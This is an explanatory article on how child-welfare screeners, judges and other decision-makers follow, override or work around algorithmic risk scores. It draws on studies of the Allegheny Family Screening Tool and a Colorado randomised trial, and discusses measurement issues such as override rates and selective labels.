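# How People Respond to Algorithmic Recommendations in Screening Decisions

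## What screening decisions are and how responses to a recommendation are measured

A screening decision is an early decision about which people or cases go on to investigation, detention, further tests or an interview. A hotline worker makes one when she decides whether to send an investigator after a call about a possibly neglected child. Other examples are a judge deciding whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, a radiologist deciding whether to call a woman back after an unclear mammogram, and a recruiter picking twenty people to interview out of four hundred applicants. People make these decisions with little information and often in a hurry. *Human vs Machine*, an article from the British research foundation Nesta, reports that social workers who field calls about possible child neglect in London boroughs said they had to get through 10 to 15 cases a day.

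Many of these people now see a risk score when they decide. The score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a stated outcome is in a given case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes how doctors use such estimates to choose treatments, banks to decide on loans, colleges to admit students and judges to detain or release defendants. The person usually makes the final decision, and may accept the system's recommendation, reject it, ignore it or work around it. Whether departing from the recommendation makes decisions better or worse is hard to establish, and much of the difficulty is in measurement.

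### From a probability to a recommendation

Developers start with records of past cases, which show what an agency knew at the time and what happened later. They use these records to fit a model that turns the facts of a new case into a probability, such as a 0.14 chance that the outcome will occur within two years. Staff often see a rank instead. If the developers sort past cases by predicted risk into twenty equal bands, 0.14 might become a score of 17, which means that the case looks riskier than about four in five earlier ones, not that it has an 85% chance of harm.

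A threshold then turns the score into a recommendation, the action that the system proposes. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an agency judges that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. It should then screen in (send on for investigation) every report with a probability above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and screen out (close without an investigation) the rest. At exactly 10%, the expected harm from screening in (0.9 × 1) equals the expected harm from screening out (0.1 × 9). The report at 0.14 gets a recommendation to screen in, even though, by the model's estimate, 86 of every 100 such reports will not end in the outcome. A recommendation therefore contains a value judgment as well as a prediction, and a worker can reasonably disagree with either. Some tools show only a score, so a researcher has to choose a threshold before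 measuring disagreement.

### Following, overriding, ignoring and working around

Suppose the system recommends screening in a report about bruises on a seven-year-old boy. The worker follows the recommendation if she reads the file, finds no reason to doubt the recommendation, and sends an investigator. She overrides it if her final decision differs, for example if she phones the school, learns that the boy fell off his bicycle in front of his class, and closes the report. She ignores it if she never opens the score and decides as she would have without it. The agency's records won't show that she ignored it, because they count any decision that matches the recommendation as a follow and any other as an override.

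A workaround is a way to get the wanted result without recording an override, such as changing the inputs. The worker might leave an uncle with a long police record off the form, rerun the score and get a 9. An adversarial response is action meant to defeat the system's influence on a decision, rather than disagreement about one case. A whole unit might agree to enter "unknown" for every household member so that the scores become meaningless.

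*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) sorts practitioners in children's services by how they combine a tool with their own judgment. It builds on the economist Herbert Simon's observation that administrators "satisfice", or settle for a decision that is good enough given their time and information. Snow coined "artificing" for what remains of this habit once practitioners have a tool. In expert artificing, the practitioner adds professional intuition to the tool's output, while in biased artificing she adds mental shortcuts, such as being alarmed by a case because a similar one went wrong last week. Snow's other two types are algorithm aversion, defined as ignoring the tool, and automation bias, defined as deferring to it.

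Snow interviewed thirteen people. Nine showed expert artificing, and seven of those nine also showed biased artificing. Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it (two people fell under more than one heading). The one case of deference is doubtful, since the practitioner was responding to a child with five warning flags and may simply have been cautious. Five of the thirteen worked at sites where the tool was not in active use, so their answers were hypothetical, and all thirteen accounts were self-reports. The typology is useful as vocabulary, but the proportions are weak evidence of how common each response is. The typology also omits workarounds.

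### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a system's output when one's own information should have led to a different decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that researchers first described it in aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka distinguished two errors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In an error of commission, she follows the aid's directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. A hotline worker commits an error of omission when she passes over an alarming detail because the score is low. She commits an error of commission when she sends an investigator because of a high score that she could see belongs to another family.

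One of Skitka's experiments put 80 students through simulated flights, some with a monitoring aid that announced events and some without. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Despite this severe automation bias, students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right.

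Algorithm aversion means discounting a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the name and reported five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, chose it less often, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They had little reason to avoid the model, because they saw the same data about each applicant as it used and had to pick one forecaster for all ten paid rounds. Screening staff, by contrast, decide case by case and often have private information, meaning things they know about a case that the model does not.

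Because workers may have private information, following a recommendation does not prove automation bias, and departing from it does not prove aversion. The worker who learned about the bicycle had a good reason to close the report. Another worker who checks a high score against the file, finds that it fits and sends an investigator has not simply deferred to the algorithm. Both decisions should be judged by whether they show appropriate reliance, which means following the recommendation when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found that researchers still do not agree on how to measure it.

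In the cleanest method, people decide twice, before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues with four outcomes. If the first decision was right and the advice wrong, keeping the decision is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the first decision was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the decision is incorrect self-reliance. Cases in which the person already agreed with the advice are excluded because they don't show whether it influenced her. Studies that record only final decisions cannot distinguish these cases, a weakness that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out.

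Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this two-step design, and 20 used novices. One risk of asking for a first decision is that people may cling to it. Working agencies seldom ask for one, so evidence from real hotlines and courts mostly consists of a recommendation and a final decision, and researchers have to work out from those two how much the recommendation mattered.

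### Why an override rate does not measure quality

The easiest figure for agencies to report is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff override. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of which are right, and two workers each override 100 of the 1,000.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 900 | 800 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 100 |
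| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 100 | 0 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 100% | 80% |

Worker A corrects every error in the recommendations, while Worker B corrects none and adds 100 new ones. If a third worker overrode 100 recommendations at random, on average 90 of them would have been right and 10 wrong, and 82% of that worker's final decisions would be correct.

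Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person follows a right recommendation plus the share in which she overrides a wrong one. It follows that

final accuracy − system accuracy = wrong recommendations overridden − right recommendations overridden,

with both terms on the right as shares of all cases. A worker improves on the system only if more than half of her overrides are correct. The rate does set a limit once the system's accuracy is known: Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person who overrides more than twice the system's error rate must do worse than the system alone. For a system that is right 90% of the time, that point is an override rate of 20%. Below it, anything from a large gain to a large loss is possible.

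Complementarity means that a person and a system together decide better than either would alone. Worker A, using the system, decides better than the system alone, but the table does not show how well she would have done without it. Complementarity is not the usual result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

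Their own experiment shows how people can appear to judge advice better when they are only following it more often. In it, 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more often, although agreement had no bearing on whether the advice was right. When the assessments conflicted, behaviour did not change. If advice is usually right, people can raise their accuracy just by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

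Interpreting an override rate also requires knowing its denominator and the direction of the overrides. If a system recommends screening in 100 reports for investigation and closing the other 900, and staff override 40 of the 100 and 18 of the 900, the overall override rate is only 5.8%, even though staff rejected 40% of the recommendations to investigate and 2% of the recommendations to close.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

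The table is based on the assumption that we know which of the 1,000 recommendations were right, but in screening we rarely do. One reason is the selective labels problem, which arises when an outcome is observed only for cases decided one way. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would miss trial only if a judge releases him. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the opposite pattern at child-abuse hotlines, where the outcome is observed only if a worker intervenes by screening the report in.

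Suppose workers screen in 400 of 1,000 reports, and investigators find harm in 120 of those. A new model would also have screened in 400 reports, 300 that the workers screened in and 100 that they closed. Investigators found harm in 110 of the 300, but nobody investigated the other 100. Investigators would therefore have found harm in somewhere between 110 and 210 of the model's 400 reports, compared with 120 of the workers' 400, and the range can't be narrowed from the records.

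Filling the gap with similar-looking cases is risky, because the worker may have closed a report because of something she heard on the phone and never typed in. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded information compounds the problem. The gap also affects training. A model trained only on screened-in reports estimates how likely harm is among cases that a human already found worrying, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, but the agency will apply it to every call.

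A randomised trial solves part of this. D'Amour (2025) explains why in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 1,000 reports to workers without a score and 1,000 to workers with one. The first group screens in 400 reports, and investigators find harm in 120. The second group screens in 380, and investigators find harm in 130. Needless investigations fall from 280 to 250. Nobody knows the true number of harmful reports, T, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. The first group missed T − 120 harmful reports and the second missed T − 130, so the score led workers to miss 10 fewer, whatever T is.

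The calculation is valid only if the outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it. It would fail, for example, if an investigator searched harder after seeing a high score. The trial also cannot show exactly how the model would perform by itself, because workers closed some reports that the model would have screened in. D'Amour describes upper and lower bounds on that performance, and a trial can narrow the gap between them but not eliminate it.

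### What the model predicts and what the worker must decide

Even with complete outcome data, developers must choose which outcome to predict. They need one that an agency records reliably, so a child-welfare model may predict placement in foster care, as the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does. The hotline worker, however, has to decide whether the allegation, if true, means that a child may be in danger and someone should investigate. Placement depends on harm, but also on what caseworkers and courts later decide and on whether a relative can take the child in. Similarly, a pretrial score may count any new arrest when the judge is worried about violence. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) observe that algorithms often "predict one thing, while hoping for another". One of their examples is a system that learns to reproduce radiologists' on-the-spot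 diagnoses when its designers want the radiologists' considered ones.

Whether an override counts as a mistake can depend on whether it is judged by later foster care placement or by what the worker had to decide that day. Suppose a babysitter has injured an infant whose parents have no history with the agency. The system recommends closing the report because the chance of foster care is low, but the worker sends someone that afternoon. In another case, a caller complains that a child keeps arriving at school without a coat, and the family's long file produces a high score. The worker knows that the school has already found a coat and closes the report. If the infant stays with the parents and the other child enters care a year later for unrelated reasons, a researcher who uses placement as the test will record both overrides as mistakes, though both may have been right for the decision the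 worker faced.

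## Child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016 its child-abuse hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The county let several research teams analyse its records and watch its staff at work, and the tool has become one of the most closely studied of its kind.

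### From the call to the decision

Under Pennsylvania law, the county must investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, most of which are about neglect, and the score is used only for these. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that a call screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its write-up. The screener questions the caller and looks up the children and adults in county databases, which include records of earlier reports, arrests and mental health treatment. She then enters the details and runs the tool.

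The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the report in. Each estimate became a rank from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest rank that any child in the report had received from either model. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a report about two children. The first child ranks 1 for a new report and 15 for placement, and the second ranks 10 and 3, so the screener sees only a 15.

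The screener recommends screening the report in or out. A supervisor, who can see the report, the recommendation and the score, makes the final decision, and can ask for more information first if the report has too little. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners making their recommendation before they run the tool, but *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) lists the score among the information screeners use to make that recommendation. It would be possible to tell whether the score had changed a screener's mind only if she made her recommendation before seeing it.

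A placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still close the report if she documented her reasons. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screened in only 66% of the cases displayed as mandatory, an override rate of 34%. Cheng and colleagues give a rate of 21%. The first rate is a share of cases, based on the flag that staff saw on the screen up to the end of 2017, while the second is a share of children, based on scores recalculated later.

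The tool still appears to be in use in 2026. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page describes it as part of how staff respond to reports, and *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) treats the third version, in place since July 2019, as the latest. Later versions predict only removal from the home. According to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners now see "high-risk protocol" instead of a number when the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. They see "low-risk protocol" when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Each message sets a default decision, which supervisors can reject.

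### Wrong scores on the screen

In the tool's early years, a software fault gave the model wrong inputs because some database queries returned zero instead of the count in the records. For example, if a family had been the subject of four earlier reports but the query returned zero, the tool might display a score of 9 instead of 16. The screener did not know about the fault, but she could still open the family's file and count the four reports.

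De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to study whether workers depart from a score when it is wrong. Their data covered 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) that had a displayed score and that staff were free to screen in or out. For each referral, they had the score shown on the screen and a score recalculated later from corrected inputs. The two were usually equal or close. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, the recalculated score would have been unrelated to their decisions among referrals with the same displayed score.

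Staff screened in 66% of all cases displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those that would not have been flagged with corrected inputs. The 66% includes these wrongly flagged cases, so the rate for correctly flagged cases must have been somewhat higher. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not give the number of cases behind these percentages.

Workers responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those with an underestimated score and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who never see the score, then opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases that reached them, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help, at least in the investigators' judgment.

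Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance in 14,475 referrals, after adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. When the displayed score was too low, the screen-in rate was 12 percentage points higher than for referrals correctly shown the same score. When it was too high, the rate was about 4 points lower. Workers corrected far more for underestimates, which could leave a child without an investigation, than for overestimates, which could lead to a needless one. They suggest that staff may care more about avoiding a missed case, and that overestimates may be harder to spot.

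These results are good evidence that workers did not blindly defer to the scores, but weaker evidence that they noticed errors in them. A worker who never looked at the score and judged every case from the file would produce much the same pattern, because her decisions would follow the correct records. Consistent with this, the screen-in rate among cases that should have been mandatory was about the same whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

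However, workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they cannot simply have ignored it. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but for cases with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more it rose from 58% to 71%. If the displayed number made no difference to these cases, something else must have caused the rise. Perhaps the tool's arrival led staff to read the files more closely, or perhaps the underestimated cases were alarming in ways the data don't capture.

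The recalculation may account for part of the pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that records change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation can reveal such facts, so some cases may have received a higher recalculated score because workers had screened them in. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

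The benchmark is also a corrected score rather than the child's actual outcome. Staff screened in 57% of the wrongly flagged cases, but a case with a corrected score of 16 may still deserve an investigation, so we can't tell how many of those decisions were mistakes. Finally, the scores were wrong because of faulty inputs that workers could check for themselves. The study doesn't show whether workers would recognise a bad forecast made from correct records, a kind of error that every statistical model makes.

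### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers could compensate for the fault only because they had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups: 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived; 16 juniors, who had started afterwards and handled at least 300; and 49 temporary or occasional staff. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they made up for scores that were too low, so learning the job before the tool arrived in 2016 does not seem to have been necessary.

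In ordinary use, though, seniors' decisions were less closely aligned with the score than juniors'. Across 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point increase in the chance of a screen-in when a senior handled the call, and a 1.1 percentage point increase when a junior did. Between scores of 1 and 20, the total increase was about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors also screened in more referrals at almost every score.

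Experience may not explain why senior screeners relied less on the score, because the temporary staff, who used the tool least often, resembled them. Supervisors also said that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which could explain part of the difference. Cheng and Chouldechova make no claim about who decided better.

### What workers knew and what they guessed

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the county's office observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners make seven recommendations and supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool, and asked them to think aloud.

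Workers talked a lot about information the model did not have. In one case the score seemed high because of a father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, and the model had no record of the visit. Workers also discounted scores that seemed to reflect a custody dispute in which the parents kept reporting each other. Since 2018 the model has used the type of allegation, but only in broad categories such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict", so it cannot distinguish a worrying account from one with little substance.

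Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which the score may have been a reasonable forecast but a poor guide to the decision. A judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child in juvenile detention. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

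Workers knew much less about the tool than about the families. The county had deliberately told them little about the model because the model's designers feared that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners made a game of betting on the score before it appeared. They also ran the tool without a relative and then with that relative included, and compared the results.

The workers were partly right about how the tool scores reports. As they believed, previous reports, younger children and more adults in a report tend to raise the score. But some thought that any additional person raised it, when a larger number of children lowers it, and some thought that the tool still used public-assistance records, which it had dropped in November 2018. One supervisor ran the same report several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

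These guesses affected decisions. A worker who thinks a custody dispute has inflated a score will discount it, and if something else raised the score, she may be discounting a real warning. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, for fear of raising the score unfairly.

Some workers also admitted to following scores they did not believe and screening in reports against their own judgment. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but several people sensed that there was a limit and that they had sometimes exceeded it. "Someone's watching," one supervisor said. Supervisors also felt pressure against screening in reports, because investigators complained about being sent on visits that seemed pointless. The investigators had not seen the score,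 so they could not tell why a supervisor had ordered the visit.

The override form added to the pressure. The tool's designers meant the form's written explanation to make supervisors reflect and let them report bad scores. Workers found it tedious, and any replies they got tended to explain why the score was right. Some gave up sending feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before. A falling override rate in this office could therefore reflect workers giving up on objecting as easily as better scores.

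Workers did not always describe their own reliance on the score accurately. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score. The screener said, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the threshold at which screening in is mandatory.

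Many workers also objected to what the tool predicts, because they saw their job as judging whether a child was safe now. One pointed out that an investigation itself raises the chance of removal, since only the county can remove a child. Still, all four supervisors and some screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One found the score helpful when a caller described a dirty house, because it was hard to tell a risk to the child from one's own distaste. Workers got little help from scores in the middle, from about 10 to 14, and generally disregarded them.

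The 13 accounts show how workers could have corrected for the faulty scores, since they routinely checked the tool against the files and the callers' stories. But Kawakami and colleagues did not track what happened to the children, so their study does not show how often private information led to a better decision, or how often workers used it to defend a decision they had already made.

### Racial disparities and the choice of baseline

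About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports to the hotline involve a Black child. Two groups of researchers studied how workers and the tool together affect this disparity, and their findings seem at first to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced a disparity that the tool would have produced, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced a disparity in the workers' decisions.

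Cheng and colleagues compared what workers did with a hypothetical rule that would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more and screen out the rest. In their original data, the rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9. The county then sent the researchers an updated dataset that removed errors in how it identified individual children and active cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with these results:

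| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The rule alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers with the tool had a much smaller gap than the rule would have had, but almost the same gap as workers had before the tool. The rule's gap would have been larger partly because the rule would have led to investigations of many more families. In the updated data, the rule would have screened in about 59% of these children, while workers screened in about 47%. In the original data, Cheng and colleagues tried other thresholds from 10 to 20, and the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at each one.

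A smaller gap does not prove that workers were correcting the tool's treatment of Black families. Cheng and colleagues point out that 22.3% of all Black children in the original data were children whom the rule would have screened in but workers screened out, compared with 17.6% of all white children. But a larger share of Black children had high scores. Among children with high scores in the same data, workers screened out 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Among children with scores below the threshold of 15, workers screened in about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. Workers were therefore slightly more likely to screen in Black children than white children on both sides of the threshold, although the two groups may not have had equally high scores on each side.

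The gap can shrink anyway because even random disagreement with the rule moves both groups' rates towards 50%. Workers departed from the rule for about 36% of children. If they had reversed a random 36% of its decisions, regardless of race, the 20-point gap would have fallen to 20 × (1 − 2 × 0.36), or about 6 points. Five screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, while other workers said they never considered race, and one supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

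The data do not show whether workers or the rule decided more accurately. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule was right for 51.0% of children in the original data and workers for 46.5%. In the updated data, the rule was right for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the earlier conclusion. The measure is also unreliable, because screening a child in changes the chances of both foster care and another report.

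Rittenhouse and colleagues used a different baseline, the decisions that the same office made before it had the tool. They analysed 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to screen in or out. Before the tool, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Most of the change came from referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%. The default to investigate probably explains this, because staff had been screening out more of the high-scoring referrals about white children and the flag pushed both groups towards investigation.

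The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted. The method also depends on nothing else having changed the gap around August 2016, an assumption that randomised trials of similar scores in Colorado did not need. For removals from the home, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use abuse reports that the county must always investigate as a comparison group. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points relative to that group, but this was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

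They also found signs that decisions improved. The share of referrals that staff closed but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. The share that staff investigated without substantiating any allegation fell from 25% to 20% for Black children and from 22% to 18% for white children. However, removals reflect only the harm that the county found and acted on.

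The two findings are compatible, because workers with the tool could have a smaller gap than either the tool alone or workers alone. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is relevant to whether the county should let the tool decide without workers, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' to whether workers should have the tool.

Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, two of the 2026 paper's three authors, helped build the tool. According to Allegheny County, Vaithianathan led the team that won the contract to develop it, and Putnam-Hornstein was a member. Their paper reports results unfavorable to the tool, such as the later widening of the gap, but they were evaluating their own work. Stapleton and colleagues' figures offer a rough outside check and show a much smaller change, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Stapleton and colleagues counted children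 instead of referrals, which Rittenhouse and colleagues used, and started their "before" period in 2015 instead of 2010.

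## Child-welfare teams given an optional risk score

In Allegheny County, one screener handles a report, a supervisor makes the decision, and the default is to investigate reports with the highest scores. In some counties in Colorado and elsewhere in the western United States, a team of social workers discusses each report and decides together, and may use the score as extra information or ignore it. Researchers have studied three such counties. In one, a randomised trial found that children had fewer injuries when teams could see a score. In the other two, the score seemed to change few decisions.

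### How a screening team decides

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe the routine in the Colorado county where they ran the trial. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning to review the reports that have arrived since the last meeting. A team has about five members, including at least one supervisor. One member looks up records while another types notes into a shared document. The team reads out the caller's account, goes over the family's history with the agency and any criminal records, and talks until everyone agrees on a decision. The teams screen in about 30% of reports. Some families whose reports are screened out get a visit or an offer of voluntary services, but many never learn that anybody reported them.

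The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child welfare agencies, which the workers could look up. The score doesn't use the new allegation, which the team has and which is often the most important fact in the case. A child whose family has no history may therefore get a very low score when someone reports sexual abuse, even though state law requires an investigation. Another child may get a 19 because the family has a long history, even though the new complaint doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

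Managers encouraged teams to consult the score, but teams faced no penalty for ignoring it. The tool made no recommendation, so the county had no override rate to report. Researchers can compare cases in which the team looked at the score with cases in which it did not, but the two groups may differ from the start, for example if teams look mainly when a case worries them. Randomly choosing which cases have a score available avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of offering a score, which will be smaller than the effect of reading one if some teams don't look.

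### The randomised trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The county's software assigned each household to have a score or not, and children kept their assignment if somebody reported them again. The 4,681 observations are individual children, who appeared in 2,832 referrals. For a household without a score, the team opened the tool and found none. When a score was available, the team recorded it in at least 73% of cases, and some teams may have looked at the score without making a note.

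Grimon and Mills measured harm starting 30 days after the referral, using statewide hospital records. These records cover children whether or not the agency investigated them, so the trial largely avoids the selective labels problem. The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without a score | Change with a score | p-value |
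|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Combined harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that proper care might have prevented. Visits of all six kinds fell, while the share of children investigated stayed the same.

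These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The fall in injuries is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and their alternative methods gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. They also did not register the analysis of the worst 1%. Children in that group scored between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean, so a few of them can change the average a lot. Grimon and Mills estimate that the risk score kept about 20 children out of this group.

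The randomisation also had mistakes. The organisation running the software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded, and a later correction moved 80 children from the group without a score to the group with one. When Grimon and Mills made the extreme assumption that children who switched had no harmful visits, the effect on the index shrank to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101).

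Two other checks suggest the effect was real. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families had not stopped seeking care. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, the team tried to see it but the tool failed to show it. Those children did no better than the group without scores.

### Which children the teams investigated

Since teams with a score investigated as many children as teams without one, the gain probably came from investigating different children. At each score level, teams with and without the score screened in about the same share of children, so seeing the score did not shift investigations towards high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills point out that the current allegation often matters more than family history, and that many high-scoring families have had a recent visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous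 year.

A score can change which families a team investigates without changing how many it investigates at each score. Suppose two families both have a score of 12, and the team will investigate one of them. If the team doesn't see the scores, it spends most of its time piecing together the first family's long file and decides to investigate that family. If it sees them, it gets through the history faster and notices that the second family's caller described a violent new partner, so it investigates the second family instead.

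Two results suggest that teams chose better when they had the score. Children whom teams screened out later suffered less harm when a score had been available, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder.

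This explanation holds only if investigations prevent a good deal of harm. If investigations account for the whole 0.05 fall in the average, and teams investigate only 30% of children, the average benefit of an investigation must have risen by 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17 standard deviations. By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. An increase of 0.17 is possible if the teams found children who badly needed help, but it is large, and the trial did not randomise investigations.

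Grimon and Mills think the score drew attention to information that complements it, and they looked for signs of this in the teams' notes. When a score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% (significant only at the 10% level), and the share with words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. A model used to predict from the notes' topics whether the team had a score did only slightly better than guessing (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The tool also lists a separate score for each child, which could lead a note-taker to mention siblings without any deeper change in the discussion.

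The kinds of case that improved are better evidence for the explanation. Nearly all the reduction in harm was in complicated referrals, whether Grimon and Mills defined these as cases with notes expressing uncertainty, those that took at least 15 minutes, or those in which the child had recently been to hospital. A summary of the family's history should help most in such cases. However, these cases also had more harm to begin with, which left more room for improvement. Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that displaying any number might have helped by reminding workers to think about family history.

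### Teams with a score compared with the algorithm alone

The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not. The algorithm could not decide any cases alone, because state law requires some investigations that a score would not trigger. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

They used the children without a score and sorted them by what the workers did and what the rule would have done:

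- If the workers and the rule agreed, Grimon and Mills used the child's actual outcome.
- If the workers investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without an investigation. This favours the algorithm.
- If the workers closed the report and the rule would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's later harm, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

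When the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation, teams with a score did better than even this generous version of the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. When it was larger, the two did about equally well. The estimates therefore suggest, but do not establish, that the teams and the score complement each other.

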